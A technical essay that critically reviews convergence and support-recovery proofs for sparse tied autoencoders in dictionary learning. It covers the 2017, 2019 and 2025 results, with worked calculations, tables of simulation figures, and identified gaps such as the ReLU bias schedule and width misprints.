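The factor s² comes from how the proof bounds e. When feature i is present, the sum of the other active features enters the gradient through the network's output and, with the opposite sign, through the data. With the true dictionary and no threshold, these contributions cancel exactly. The proof bounds them separately, which leaves an error of up to about s√(2δ + μ + 1/n) relative to m1²·s/n. It also wrongly treats one of them as small cross-talk, but the bound used for the others covers it. A proof that kept the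 cancellation might work under weaker conditions.

### A small gradient in a small ball

A unit has zero gradient on any data point where it is inactive. Near the dictionary, each unit is active on a fraction s/n of the data, so its average gradient carries a factor s/n however good the weights are. The theorem also shows that the gradient is small even on the data points that contain the feature. This is close to a continuity result. The gradient is zero at the features when there is no cross-talk and no threshold, and the conditions make the cross-talk, the threshold and the weight error all tend to zero.

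For gradient descent to approach the feature, the pull α(w_i − a_i) has to outweigh the rest of the gradient. With all strengths equal to 1, the pull is at most about δ·s/n, and the proof's bound on the rest is always larger. For s = 3, δ = 0.01 and μ = 0.03, the lowest incoherence that the reference dimensions allow, the pull is at most 0.01 and the bound on the rest is 0.67, both in units of s/n. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the gradient points away from the feature everywhere in the ball.

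According to Arora and colleagues, a convergence proof would need g · (w_i − a_i), where g is the update direction, to be at least a constant times ‖w_i − a_i‖², plus a constant times ‖g‖², minus a small error. This condition constrains the direction of g. A bound on the length of g alone gives the inequality only with an error term so large that the inequality guarantees nothing inside the ball.

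Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper has no analysis of gradient dynamics and no convergence rates. They also say it shows that the loss has critical points near the dictionary. The theorem doesn't prove this, because a gradient can be small throughout a region without being zero anywhere in it, as happens when the bias is nonzero.

### One feature and a fixed bias

If the dictionary is square and orthogonal and the codes are non-negative, the true features with zero bias reconstruct the data perfectly, so they are a global minimum. An overcomplete dictionary needs a threshold to keep absent features from activating, and this threshold moves the minimum away from the true features.

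Let each data point be a single feature a with strength 1. As long as the weights are close to the features, the other units stay below the threshold, so each unit can be treated separately. Split the weight vector into a part along the feature and a part v at right angles to it, w = c·a + v. The unit outputs c − ε, and the loss on this data point is

½(1 − c(c − ε))² + ½(c − ε)²‖v‖².

The second term is smallest at v = 0, so the loss does favour the right direction. But at c = 1 and v = 0 the network returns (1 − ε)a, and the slope of the loss in c is −ε(2 − ε). The loss still falls as the weight vector gets longer. It reaches zero at

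c = (ε + √(ε² + 4)) / 2,

which is slightly more than 1 + ε/2. A threshold of 0.1 gives c = 1.05, and a threshold of 0.5 gives c = 1.28.

The extra length exactly offsets what the ReLU subtracts, so shrinkage disappears in this example, but cross-talk grows by the same factor as the length. With ε = 0.5 and c = 1.28, the unit behaves like one of length 1 with a threshold of 0.39. If strengths vary, some error remains at the minimum.

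With the theorem's threshold, which is ε = 2s(δ + μ) for strength 1, the minimum lies more than s(δ + μ) from the feature, which is always more than δ. So for this simplest kind of data, the ball in which the theorem bounds the gradient contains no stationary point. The theorem still holds because the slope −ε(2 − ε) tends to zero as ε does. If ε stayed fixed as n grew, the gradient on the data points containing the feature would stay fixed too, and the bound would fail. For general data, the same effect appears as a term −2·m1·ε·s/n in α. The threshold therefore has to vanish, and a vanishing threshold can keep absent features inactive only if cross-talk vanishes too.

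The vector c·a still points exactly along a, so it recovers the feature's direction. The result also depends on holding the biases fixed. At c = 1 the loss is ½ε², so training the bias too would push ε towards zero until units for absent features began to activate.

### What the simulations measured

Rangamani and colleagues generated random Gaussian dictionaries with d = 100 and n from 256 to 4,096. For each they drew 5,000 data points with n^p active features, where p was 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, which gives only about 1 to 2.3 active features. The feature strengths were spread evenly between 1 and 10. They set the threshold to 0.3·m1·s·(δ + μ) and measured the gradient at 200 random points where each weight vector was δ/2 from its feature. They chose δ = n^(−2p), so these distances ranged from 0.09 to 0.45.

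The table gives the average gradient norm per unit at the lowest and highest p, and its ratio to s/n.

| n | Gradient, p = 0.01 | Ratio to s/n | Gradient, p = 0.1 | Ratio to s/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0137 | 3.3 | 0.0095 | 1.4 |
| 512 | 0.0058 | 2.8 | 0.0071 | 1.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.0025 | 2.4 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.0011 | 2.1 | 0.0031 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.0006 | 2.3 | 0.0026 | 4.6 |

The gradient falls as n grows, and the paper takes its agreement with s/n as confirmation of the theorem, but the rarity of the features alone produces a gradient of order s/n. The theorem predicts that the ratio of the gradient to s/n goes to zero. In these runs, that ratio drifts down at p = 0.01 and up at p = 0.1.

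This is also weak evidence against the theorem, because the runs don't meet its conditions. With d fixed at 100, adding features raises μ instead of lowering it. The authors put ξ at about 0.1, and the theorem needs p below ξ/2, so p = 0.1 is outside its range and p = 0.05 is on the border. They acknowledge that they couldn't sample dictionaries of growing size at a fixed ξ. The sample is also small. At n = 4,096 and one active feature per point, a feature appears about 1.2 times on average in 5,000 points, and roughly three in ten never appear.

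Their evidence for a local minimum is a set of plots. They moved all the weights away from the true dictionary in one random direction and found that both the loss and the gradient norm fell steadily as the weights returned. This test can barely detect the problem in the one-feature calculation. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 0.1 along each feature, and it is as often negative as positive. The slopes of the loss with respect to length therefore cancel when summed over all units, and the plot shows a minimum at the true dictionary even if lengthening every weight vector would lower the loss. Lengthening all the weights together would have been a better test. For n = 256 and p = 0.01, the threshold formula gives about 2.4, compared with an average feature strength of 5.5. For a feature of average strength, the minimum would then be at c ≈ 1.2.

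*A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Mukherjee, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of the 2017 authors, extended the experiments to p = 0.5. (The thesis gives d as 50 but repeats the earlier gradient figures exactly, so either this value of d or the earlier one must be a mistake.) At p = 0.5 and n ≥ 1,024, the measured gradient is 0.00, probably because no unit was active. With 32 active features, the 2017 formula would set the threshold near 26, while no feature is stronger than 10. At p = 0.3, the loss falls slightly as the weights move away from the true dictionary, so the dictionary isn't a minimum there.

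The thesis also reports training runs in which Mukherjee started gradient descent far from the dictionary, at a distance of δ·n/5 per weight vector, and stopped when the gradient norm had dropped to 2 × 10⁻⁵ of its initial value. For p = 0.05 and 0.1, training reduced the initial distance by 96.9% to 99.4%, with larger reductions at larger n.

Those percentages overstate recovery because the weights started very far from the features. At n = 256 and p = 0.05, the weights began about 29 away from features of length 1, so the 2.3% that remained is a distance of 0.7. At n = 4,096, they began about 357 away and ended about 2.1 away. Setting every weight to zero would have given a distance of exactly 1, so the largest network finished further from the features than a network that outputs nothing. The runs show that gradient descent shrinks very large weights to a sensible size.

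## Convergence of gradient descent from a start near the truth

Whether training approaches the features depends on the gradient's direction, which a bound on its length doesn't determine. Nguyen and colleagues analysed the direction in 2019 and proved that gradient descent on a tied autoencoder moves every weight vector towards its feature at a geometric rate, provided that each vector starts close enough. Their proof for hard-threshold units holds up. Their proof for ReLU units has a gap, but a short calculation fills it and also shows that their special bias schedule is unnecessary.

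### The update and the theorem

The network has one tied unit per feature. Each training step moves the weight vector w against an approximate gradient g, averaged over the whole data distribution, and then rescales w to length 1. The gradient is approximate only because it ignores the activation function's cut-off, where the derivative does not exist. Elsewhere the derivative is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The rescaling matters more, because in the one-feature example with a fixed threshold, the loss kept falling as the weight vector grew longer than the feature, and rescaling prevents that growth.

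The theorem covers Gaussian mixtures and the same signed and non-negative sparse codes as the support theorem. In a Gaussian mixture, each data point is a single feature with strength 1 plus Gaussian noise, so the features are the cluster centres.

Let D² be the sum of the squared distances between all weight vectors and their features. In each case one step gives

new D² ≤ (1 − τ) · old D² + leftover,

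with τ between 1/2 and 1. The leftover limits how close training can get.

| Data | Activation and bias | Learning rate, order of | Leftover in D², order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Hard threshold with b = 0, or ReLU with shrinking b | n | n/d^K for a constant K > 1 |
| Signed codes | Hard threshold with b = 0 | n/s | n·s²/d² |
| Non-negative codes | Hard threshold with b = 0, or ReLU with shrinking b | n/s | s³/n |

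### The gradient for a Gaussian mixture

Suppose the data come from a mixture without noise and each unit is active only when its own feature a is present, as the support theorem guarantees near the dictionary. Let λ = w · a. When a is present, the unit outputs λ + b and the network returns (λ + b)w, so the reconstruction error is r = (λ + b)w − a. Because w has length 1, w · r = (λ + b) − λ = b.

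The gradient on this data point is (λ + b) r + (w · r) a, as in the previous section. Substituting r gives

(λ + b)² w − (λ + b) a + b a = (λ + b)² w − λ a.

The feature is present in a fraction p of the data, so the expected gradient is

g = −p·λ·a + p·(λ + b)²·w.

Gaussian noise changes nothing here as long as the support is right, because its contributions cancel exactly for a weight vector of length 1.

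When b = 0 and λ is close to 1, the gradient g is nearly p(w − a), so a gradient descent step moves w towards a. With a learning rate of 1/p, one step changes w to λa + (1 − λ²)w. If w starts at distance 0.14 from a, then λ = 0.990 and the step gives 0.990a + 0.020w, which is 0.010 from a.

### Why each step shrinks the error

The general argument starts from the condition of Arora and colleagues on the direction of g, and it also works when g contains extra terms. In symbols, the condition is

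g · (w − a) ≥ c₁‖w − a‖² + c₂‖g‖² − c₃

for positive constants c₁ and c₂ and a small error c₃. A step with learning rate ζ then gives

‖w − ζg − a‖² = ‖w − a‖² − 2ζ g · (w − a) + ζ²‖g‖²
≤ (1 − 2c₁ζ)‖w − a‖² − ζ(2c₂ − ζ)‖g‖² + 2ζc₃.

If ζ is at most 2c₂, the middle term does not increase the bound, and each step shrinks the squared distance by the factor 1 − 2c₁ζ until it reaches about c₃/c₁. The argument does not use a loss function, so it also applies to approximate gradients.

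For the mixture, Nguyen and colleagues prove the inequality with 2c₁ = p(λ − 2δ²) and 2c₂ = 1/(pλ), where δ is the distance from w to a. At δ = 0.14 and ζ = 1/p, this gives τ = 0.95. The condition on the learning rate ζ must hold for every feature, so ζ can't exceed the smallest value of 1/(pλ). The paper gives the largest value instead, which works only if all features are about equally common.

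The last step rescales the vector to length 1. The paper's lemma on rescaling uses the triangle inequality twice and loses a factor of 2, so it shows only that the rescaled vector is about as close to a as w was before the gradient step. A direct geometric argument gives a tighter bound: if a vector lies at distance e < 1 from a, rescaling it to length 1 leaves it within e/cos(θ/2) of a, where sin θ = e. For e = 0.14, rescaling increases the distance by at most a quarter of a percent.

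### The ReLU bias

For a ReLU unit on mixture data, support recovery requires b to be about −δ or lower. The descent lemma also requires |(λ + b)² − λ| ≤ 2(1 − λ). As λ approaches 1 during training, this second condition forces b towards 0, so any constant negative bias eventually violates it. This is why Nguyen and colleagues shrink the bias as they train.

The bias b starts at −1/log d and follows the rule b ← √(1 − τ)·b. The distance to the feature shrinks by the same factor at each step, so if b starts below −δ, it stays below −δ.

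The schedule satisfies the support condition but not the descent condition. The right-hand side of the descent condition, 2(1 − λ), equals δ². With b = −δ, the left-hand side is about 2δ, which is much larger. When δ = 0.14, the two sides are 0.27 and 0.02. At this δ, the lemma holds only for biases down to about −δ²/4, or −0.005, while the support condition requires −0.14. No bias meets both conditions at any stage of training. This conflict does not appear in the printed proof because the proof approximates (λ + b)² − λ by λ² − λ, which drops the term 2λb.

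The conclusion survives all the same, because the lemma measures the distance before the rescaling. Let θ be the angle between w and a, and let q = (λ + b)². With ζ = 1/p, the step produces λa + (1 − q)w. Its component at right angles to a is (1 − q) sin θ, and its component along a is (2 − q) cos θ. Rescaling does not change the angle, so the new angle θ′ satisfies

tan θ′ = tan θ · (1 − q)/(2 − q).

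For any bias between −λ and 0, q lies between 0 and 1 and the factor is at most 1/2, so every step at least halves the tangent of the angle, even when the bias is fixed.

The table shows the distance from w to a after every step. The middle column uses τ = 3/4, so the bias halves at each step.

| Step | Hard threshold, b = 0 | ReLU, b starts at −0.14 and halves | ReLU, b = −0.14 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
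| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.00000002 | 0.0037 | 0.0063 |
| 3 | practically 0 | 0.00024 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | practically 0 | 0.000008 | 0.00027 |

In both ReLU columns, the first step takes the unscaled vector from a distance of 0.14 to one of 0.27, which is why the lemma fails. Nearly all of that error is extra length, which rescaling removes.

The same formula holds, up to the leftover, for non-negative codes with varying strengths if q is the mean of (λx + b)² divided by the mean of x², both taken over the data points that contain the feature, and the learning rate is changed to match.

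The fixed bias is also safer. The calculation assumes that no unit responds to another unit's feature, and a shrinking bias eventually breaks this assumption because μ does not shrink. For example, ten random cluster centres in 1,024 dimensions have a largest inner product of about 0.09, and a bias that starts at −0.14 is only −0.07 after one halving. The paper's support condition, μ ≤ δ/s, also fails once δ drops below sμ, so for ReLU units the theorem as printed can't guarantee that the weights get closer than sμ to the true features.

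### Several active features

With signed codes, the other active units also respond a little to a, since w_j · a is rarely zero, and each adds a multiple of w_j to the output. Averaged over the data, these additions shift the target of unit i by about

(s/n) · Σ_{j≠i} (w_j · a) w_j.

For a well-spread dictionary, the shift has length at most of order s/d. It does not vanish when the weights equal the features, so training stops at a distance of order s/d from each feature. Squaring this distance and summing over the n features gives a remaining error of order n·s²/d². Arora and colleagues get the same remaining error for a variant of Olshausen and Field's learning rule.

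If the reference case had random signs, s/d would be 0.003. This still overstates the error for a random dictionary, because most of the shift is along a, and rescaling removes that part. The part perpendicular to a is about 0.0005.

Non-negative codes are harder because the other strengths no longer average to zero, so data points that contain feature a also contain, on average, a small multiple of the sum of all other features. The proof bounds the resulting gradient terms by order p·s/√n. With a learning rate of order 1/p, this gives a distance of s/√n per feature, and the squared distances sum to s² over n features. The theorem instead gives s³/n, which is smaller by a factor of n/s, apparently because it omits the learning rate that the signed case includes. In the reference dimensions, s/√n is 0.023, while the theorem's figure would imply 0.0003. Only the larger distance follows from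 the proof, though either would count as good recovery.

### What the theorem assumes

The conditions for reading the support correctly all carry over. Every unit must start within order 1/log d of its feature, n can be at most a constant multiple of d, the noise must be small, and non-negative codes can have at most about log² d active features. The convergence theorem also requires the following:

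- The weight matrix as a whole starts close to A in spectral norm.
- The network has exactly one unit per feature, so someone has to know n in advance.
- Every step uses infinitely many fresh samples. Nguyen and colleagues leave finite samples to future work.
- All features appear in a fraction of the data of order s/n, with matching rates for pairs and triples, and the nonzero strengths are independent.
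- For mixtures, the number of clusters stays fixed as d grows. For sparse codes, the convergence proofs leave the noise out.

Equal frequencies are a strong assumption for language models, where some concepts are far rarer than others. The most common feature limits the learning rate, so a feature with a tenth of that frequency has τ near 0.1, outside the range the theorem covers. The angle calculation still shows that the feature converges, but each step removes only about 10% of the error. A feature a thousand times rarer than the most common one would need thousands of steps.

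For non-negative codes, the proof also projects the weights after each gradient step onto a set of matrices close to A. As printed, this projection depends on A, the unknown dictionary. A ball around the starting weights could probably replace this set, since the start is close to A by assumption.

### Three starting points

Nguyen and colleagues tested ReLU networks on mixtures of 10 Gaussians in 784 dimensions, with 10,000 samples and 10 hidden units. They compared three initialisations: the true means plus a random perturbation of size δ = 0.5, the top 10 principal components of the data, and random vectors. The bias started at −2.5δ and halved at every step. Training ran for 50 steps with a learning rate of 1/p = 10.

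The reconstruction loss fell from all three starts, reaching low levels even from random weights when the noise was small. The researchers then matched the learned weights to the true means as closely as possible and measured the distance between them. Gradient descent did not recover the means from the principal components or random vectors, but it did from the perturbed start, even though the perturbation of 0.5 was more than three times 1/log 784, or 0.15. The theorem's starting region is therefore probably smaller than necessary, at least for ten clusters.

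The paper doesn't explain the failures, but the bias schedule probably contributes to them. The bias starts at −1.25, too low for any unit in the three networks to be active. A perturbed unit has an inner product of about 0.9 with its mean after rescaling, so it becomes active after the bias is halved once and responds only to its own cluster. A random unit's largest inner product with any of the ten means is about 0.055. It typically needs five halvings to become active, and by then the bias is so close to zero that the unit soon responds to several clusters.

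Ten random units are also too few. If each one settled on the mean it started closest to, all ten means would have a unit in only about one run in 2,800, and on average three or four means would have none.

In this setting a low loss was still not the lowest possible. Suppose the ten means are exactly orthogonal, the tied weights have length 1, the bias is zero and there is no noise. Perfect reconstruction of a mean a_i requires the squares of its positive inner products with the units to sum to 1, so the total over all ten means must be 10. Each unit can contribute at most 1 to that total because its length is 1, so every unit must lie in the span of the means and have no negative inner products with them. Such units can reconstruct the means perfectly only if they are the means. This argument does not apply to the reversed triangle solution, because its means are not orthogonal and its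 weights have length √2.

The difference is easy to miss on a loss curve. At the lowest noise level, 0.01 per coordinate, the noise contributes about 0.04 to the loss, and completely missing one of the ten means adds only 0.05. At a noise level of 0.03, the noise contributes 0.35. Plascencia's runs also reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical learned vector had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest feature.

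### Where a close start could come from

Arora and colleagues give a procedure that provably finds a starting point near the truth. It picks two data points u and v, gives every fresh data point y the weight (y · u)(y · v), and averages the weighted matrices y yᵀ. The weight tends to be large when y contains a feature that u and v share. If they share exactly one, that feature dominates the average, and the average's top singular vector is close to it. The procedure keeps this vector only if the second singular value is much smaller than the first and the vector is not one it has already found. It estimates every feature to within order 1/log d and does not need to know n.

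This method takes considerable computation. In the reference case, about one pair of data points in 1,800 shares a feature. Finding all 16,384 features takes about 160,000 such pairs, so the method must try around 290 million pairs in total, each with its own 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. The proof also requires signed strengths with mean zero, because several unwanted terms cancel only then. Finally, it requires μ to be at most of order 1/(s log³ d), which is 0.001 in the reference case if the unknown constant is set to 1. Every dictionary of this size has μ of at least 0.03.

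Liang, Fattahi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, say they know of no practical implementation of such schemes. They study square dictionaries and use a simple warm-up instead. It starts from the identity matrix with a threshold so high that every code is zero, then gradually lowers the threshold. Once some codes become nonzero, the dictionary moves towards the true one until it is close enough for fast convergence. The run they show has only 5 features and 100 samples, and they leave a proof to future work. *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding* (2017) gives a provable initialisation for another special case, dictionaries whose features have few nonzero coordinates.

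A network with many spare units also doesn't need a careful start. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough random units, each feature has at least one unit that aligns well with it and only weakly with the other features. This is impossible with only one unit per feature, the setting of the 2019 theorem.

### Autoencoders after 2019

*On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to tied autoencoders whose units switch on and off in groups. It proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the true dictionary with a constant bias, and presents the constant bias as an advantage over the shrinking bias used in 2019. The proof assumes that the weight vectors within a group stay orthonormal. This fixes their lengths, as rescaling does, so the result is consistent with the angle calculation for single units. The proof still requires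 infinite data and a start close to the true dictionary.

The simulation tested conditions well outside those covered by the theory. It used 10,000 noisy data points in 950 dimensions, with 3 of 500 two-unit groups active in each. The initial weights had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the true features, which for unit vectors is a distance of about 1.3. Training still reduced the error, and the group-sparse network came closer to the dictionary than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. However, the initial weights were a heavily perturbed copy of the dictionary, so each unit started out slightly more correlated with its own feature than with the others, an advantage that independent random weights would not have.

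Some related methods have guarantees with finitely many samples. The method of Arora and colleagues needs on the order of n·s fresh samples per step, up to logarithmic factors. In the reference case that is about 49,000 samples, enough for each feature to appear nine times. But their update omits the encoder's part of the gradient and uses the sign of each code entry instead of its value, so the sample bound does not cover a tied autoencoder.

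Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, study a model closer to an autoencoder. Their encoder keeps the s largest responses, and they prove that gradient descent on a finite sample recovers orthogonal features from a nearby start. With three active features of equal strength, the start has to lie within 0.07 of each feature. The sample size is of order n⁶/s⁵, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ data points for n = 1,024 features and s = 3, ignoring constants.

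The model predicts a hidden quantity from the answers to a set of questions, and these answers depend on the true features. Averaged over the hidden variable, the loss becomes the squared error of an autoencoder whose decoder is fixed at the true dictionary. Only the encoder has to be learned, which is much easier than learning both the encoder and the decoder from the data alone.

Other researchers have proved that autoencoders converge from random weights, but for compression. *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights reaches the global optimum in high dimensions. That optimum is a set of orthogonal directions, and any rotation of them does equally well on Gaussian data. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar analysis to sparse data and finds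 that, with a linear decoder, gradient descent from a random start converges to the same error as on data with no sparsity, without learning anything about the sparse structure.

Rangamani and colleagues left convergence from a random start as an open question in 2017. None of these later results resolves it for a tied autoencoder with one unit per feature.

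## Recovery from random weights when units fire at the right frequency

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proved convergence from random weights for networks with far more units than features and with biases that control how often each unit is active. The units in their analysis do not interact, so the result describes many independent searches for features rather than a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

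### The data

The theorem assumes the four conditions that make the dictionary unique. Chen and colleagues label them H1 (at most s active features per data point, with s constant as n grows), H2 (strengths that are not too small on average), H3 (co-occurrence in a share of cases far below 1/√n) and V1 (low incoherence).

The training theorem adds two more assumptions. The dictionary's entries are independent Gaussian numbers, which makes V1 hold automatically, and the most common feature is at most a power of log n times as frequent as the rarest. In the simplest version, each data point contains exactly s features, chosen at random, all with the same strength.

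Chen and colleagues scale the data so that each feature has a length of about √d and each code has length 1, which makes the strengths 1/√s. A unit with a weight vector of length 1 that is unrelated to the features then receives inputs with a standard deviation of 1. The reference case is the same data multiplied by √(d/s), or 18.5, so a unit aligned with a feature receives an input of 18.5 standard deviations when that feature is present.

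H3 matters in training because when feature i activates a unit, the features that accompany it also pull on the unit's weights. If each of the other n − 1 features accompanies feature i in a fraction ρ of cases, their combined pull is about √n·ρ times the length of feature i's pull. This is small only if ρ is far below 1/√n. In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as ρ approached 1/√n, which is 1/16 in that test. Nested features like those in Plascencia's failed runs violate H3 completely, so the theorem does not apply to them.

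### What each unit maximises

The network has tied weights and M units, all with the same fixed bias b < 0. It multiplies its whole output by a scale γ, so that ŷ = γ Σ z_m w_m with z_m = σ(w_m · y + b). The reconstruction error for one data point then expands to

½‖y − ŷ‖² = ½‖y‖² − γ Σ_m (w_m · y) z_m + ½γ² ‖Σ_m z_m w_m‖².

The first term does not depend on the weights. The last term is the only place where two units meet, since it contains the products w_m · w_k. Chen and colleagues divide the gradient by γ and let γ go to zero, which removes the last term. What remains is a separate problem for each unit, which is to increase the average of

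(w · y) σ(w · y + b).

Lengthening a unit's weight vector could raise this average without limit, so each training step rescales the vector to length 1 after the update w ← w + ηg. Here η is the learning rate and g is the sum of [σ(w · y + b) + (w · y) σ′(w · y + b)] y over the data.

This can lead to a feature because a unit aligned with one can score higher than a unit pointing in a random direction. For a ReLU unit with threshold t = −b, let p be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. A random direction receives roughly Gaussian inputs, and its average score would be exactly p if they were exactly Gaussian. A unit aligned with a feature scores about p on the data points without the feature. On the fraction s/n that contain it, the input is about √(d/s), which adds (s/n)(d/s) = d/n to the score. The feature stands out when p is well below d/n.

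In the reference case with p = 1/645, the threshold is 2.96. A random direction scores 0.0016 and a feature scores 0.054, about 35 times as much. The inputs have nearly the same variance in both directions. The feature scores higher because its inputs are usually small and occasionally very large, which raises the score when the threshold is high. Older statistical methods such as projection pursuit look for directions in a similar way.

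Nothing in the simplified training prevents several units from learning the same feature, so the only way to cover all features is to have enough units.

### The theorem

For equal strengths and random supports, Theorem 6.1 of the version published at ICLR 2026 has the following conditions, where ε and c are small positive constants, N is the number of data points and ≳ ignores powers of log n:

- Width: M ≳ n · p^(−s/(1−ε)²).
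- Frequency: 1/n ≲ p ≲ min{ n^(−(1+1/s)/2), n^(−2(1+ε)²/s), d^(1−c)/n }.
- Learning rate: η ≳ 1/(pN).

Then, with probability at least 1 − n^(−4ε), within 1/c steps every feature has at least one unit whose cosine similarity with it is 1 − o(1).

The width condition in the published theorem has a positive exponent, p^(s/(1−ε)²). This must be a misprint, since it would allow a network with less than one unit in the reference case. The exponent is negative in the text below the theorem and in the full version in the appendix, where the condition is log M ≳ log n + b²/(2(1−ε)²h²). With equal strengths, h² = 1/s, and e^(b²/2) is 1/p up to logarithmic factors, which gives the formula above.

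### Lucky starting weights

At the start, a unit's response to each feature, meaning the inner product of its weights with that feature, is a standard Gaussian. When a feature is present, it adds this response divided by √s to the unit's input. This exceeds the threshold t on its own only if the response is larger than t√s, which has probability of about e^(−st²/2), or p^s. So among (1/p)^s random units, about one has a large enough response to any given feature.

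This explains why the width grows exponentially with s. When a data point contains many features, each one contributes only a weak signal, which exceeds the threshold only if the initial weights are unusually favorable.

The chosen unit must also respond weakly to every other feature. The proof shows that its responses to the other features stay below about 2√(log n). This bound divided by √s must be below the threshold, which requires p ≲ n^(−2/s). For s = 1 or 2 this limit is at most 1/n, so no frequency satisfies the conditions, and the theorem applies only for s ≥ 3. It therefore excludes the sparsest data, which one would expect to be the easiest. This happens because the proof requires the competing responses to be weak for every feature's chosen unit simultaneously. A typical lucky unit's largest competing response is nearer √(2 log n), so choosing the one with the weakest competing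 responses from several lucky units would probably relax this condition.

The proof divides the network into n groups of M/n units and picks the best unit for feature i from group i. This keeps the choices separate but makes the required width n times larger, which seems unnecessary. If the proof instead picked the best unit for feature i from the whole network, the choice would depend only on a_i and the initial weights, so the other features would remain independent of it. The probability that any two features share a best unit is only about n²/M. A width of about (1/p)^s, up to logarithms, should therefore be enough.

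### Inputs that stay nearly Gaussian

Before training, the features are independent of the weights, so every input is exactly Gaussian. After one step this is no longer true, because the weights are now a weighted sum of the data and so depend on the dictionary.

The proof handles this with a technique called Gaussian conditioning. After a few steps, the weights depend on the dictionary only through a few of its projections, roughly two per step. For a Gaussian matrix, these projections are independent of the part at right angles to them, so at each step the proof can replace that part with fresh random numbers without changing the distribution of the unit's behavior. The unit's responses to the features become a Gaussian vector plus a correction whose length is of order √d·β, where β is the length of the part of w outside the plane spanned by the initial weights and the target feature. As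 long as β is small, the unit is active on a fraction p of the data that do not contain its feature, which is why Chen and colleagues regard a fixed bias as equivalent to a fixed activation frequency.

Next, the proof must show that sums over the data are close to their averages. Standard inequalities for independent terms do not apply, because two data points that share a feature have correlated inputs. McDiarmid's inequality allows such dependence, but its bound depends on the largest effect each random number could have, so it is loose for a unit that is almost always inactive. The proof instead uses an Efron–Stein inequality, which adds up the squared changes from redrawing one response at a time. Redrawing the response to feature j affects only the data points that contain j and on which the unit is active. The total is therefore at most proportional to the unit's activation frequency,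 so the sums for a rarely active unit fluctuate little.

### Two numbers per unit

All that remains is to follow two numbers: α, the cosine between the unit and its feature, and β. Write f for the frequency of the most common feature, and λ for the ratio of f to the frequency of the target feature, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues show that

1/α_new ≤ 1 + o(1) + λ · (p/(f·d)) · 1/α_old, plus a noise term,

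β_new/α_new ≤ λ · (β_old/α_old + noise).

The ratio p/(f·d) in the first line again compares p with d/n, up to the constant s. Data points with the feature pull the unit towards the feature, while the unit's chance activations on other data points mostly pull it back towards its current direction. If p is at most d^(1−c)/n, the unwanted part of 1/α shrinks by a factor of about d^c per step. Since α starts at order 1/√d, it gets close to 1 after about 1/(2c) steps. In the reference case with p = 1/645, the factor is about 120, ignoring λ and logarithms, so the formula predicts one or two steps.

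In the second line, λ is at least 1, so the bound on β/α never falls and may grow at each step. The proof therefore has to bring α close to 1 before β becomes large, which is why the features must have similar frequencies. The theorem shows that the unit reaches its feature within a constant number of steps, but because the bound may grow, the recursion does not guarantee that the unit would stay there in a longer run.

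The noise term accounts for the remaining limit on p. A unit's initial weights respond slightly to all n features, and each update pulls the unit towards all of them. When feature j is present, the unit's input is its response to j divided by √s, plus contributions from the other active features. Two data points that share only feature j have inputs with correlation 1/s, and the unit is active on both with probability about p^(2s/(s+1)). The combined pull of the other features therefore has length about √n · p^(s/(s+1)), which is smaller than the target's pull of length 1 if p is below n^(−(1+1/s)/2).

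### The frequency band

Each of the three upper limits on p prevents a different failure. The last column gives each limit's value for the reference case, ignoring ε, c and logarithms.

| p must stay below | Otherwise | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−2/s) | another feature can activate a lucky unit by itself | 1/645 |
| n^(−(1+1/s)/2) | the other features together outweigh the target | 1/645 |
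| d/n | chance activations hold the weights in place | 1/16 |

The first two happen to coincide at s = 3. For larger s the second one is stricter, and as s grows it approaches 1/√n. Since a feature's frequency f is s/n, which is of order 1/n, Chen and colleagues summarise the condition as

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d·f).

The effect is called neuron resonance because a unit finds a feature when the unit's activation frequency suits the feature's frequency. A unit can still find its feature if it is active much more often than the feature occurs, but the proof doesn't cover units that are active less often.

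The two upper limits cross at d = √n. Below this point, in what Chen and colleagues call heavy superposition, the band narrows in proportion to d, while above it the width does not depend on d. They expect language models to fall in the heavy regime because n is much larger than d. But this regime requires n to be larger than d², which is over a million features for d = 1,024 and about 17 million for d = 4,096. The reference case has 16 features per dimension, and its d of 1,024 is far above the crossing at √n = 128. With s = 3, the crossing is even lower, at d = n^(1/3), or about 25.

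Chen and colleagues tested the band by training networks over a grid of values for p and d, once with 128 features and once with 65,536. With 65,536 features, the region of good recovery lay below a line proportional to d, as predicted. With 128 features, it was a wide band above f. In the June 2025 version, they also report recovery at settings the theorem does not cover. They note that this is consistent with the theorem, whose condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that the tested algorithm differs slightly from the analysed one.

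For the reference case, the band runs from about 1/5,500, the frequency of a feature, to 1/645. The formula for large s would allow p up to √f, or 1/74, which is about nine times too high for s = 3. At the upper end of the band, a unit that has learned its feature is still active on 1 in 645 of the data points that lack it, which makes about eight false activations for every true one. The unit can still learn the right direction because true activations are several times stronger and always push its weights the same way. The theorem therefore neither requires nor guarantees support recovery, which the 2017 and 2019 proofs depend on.

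The logarithms hidden in ≳ matter a lot at this size. One step of the proof requires p to be well above s·f·(log n)³, which is 0.5 in the reference case, hundreds of times the upper limit. With every unknown constant set to 1 and s = 3, there is room between the two limits only when n exceeds roughly 10¹⁷. The band is a useful prediction of which frequencies work, and the experiments support it, but the proof does not establish it for any network that could be built.

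### The width in the reference case

If we ignore ε and the logarithms and choose the highest permitted frequency, p = n^(−2/3), the width condition gives n · (n^(2/3))³ = n³ units. For 16,384 features, that is about 4 × 10¹² units, or 270 million per feature.

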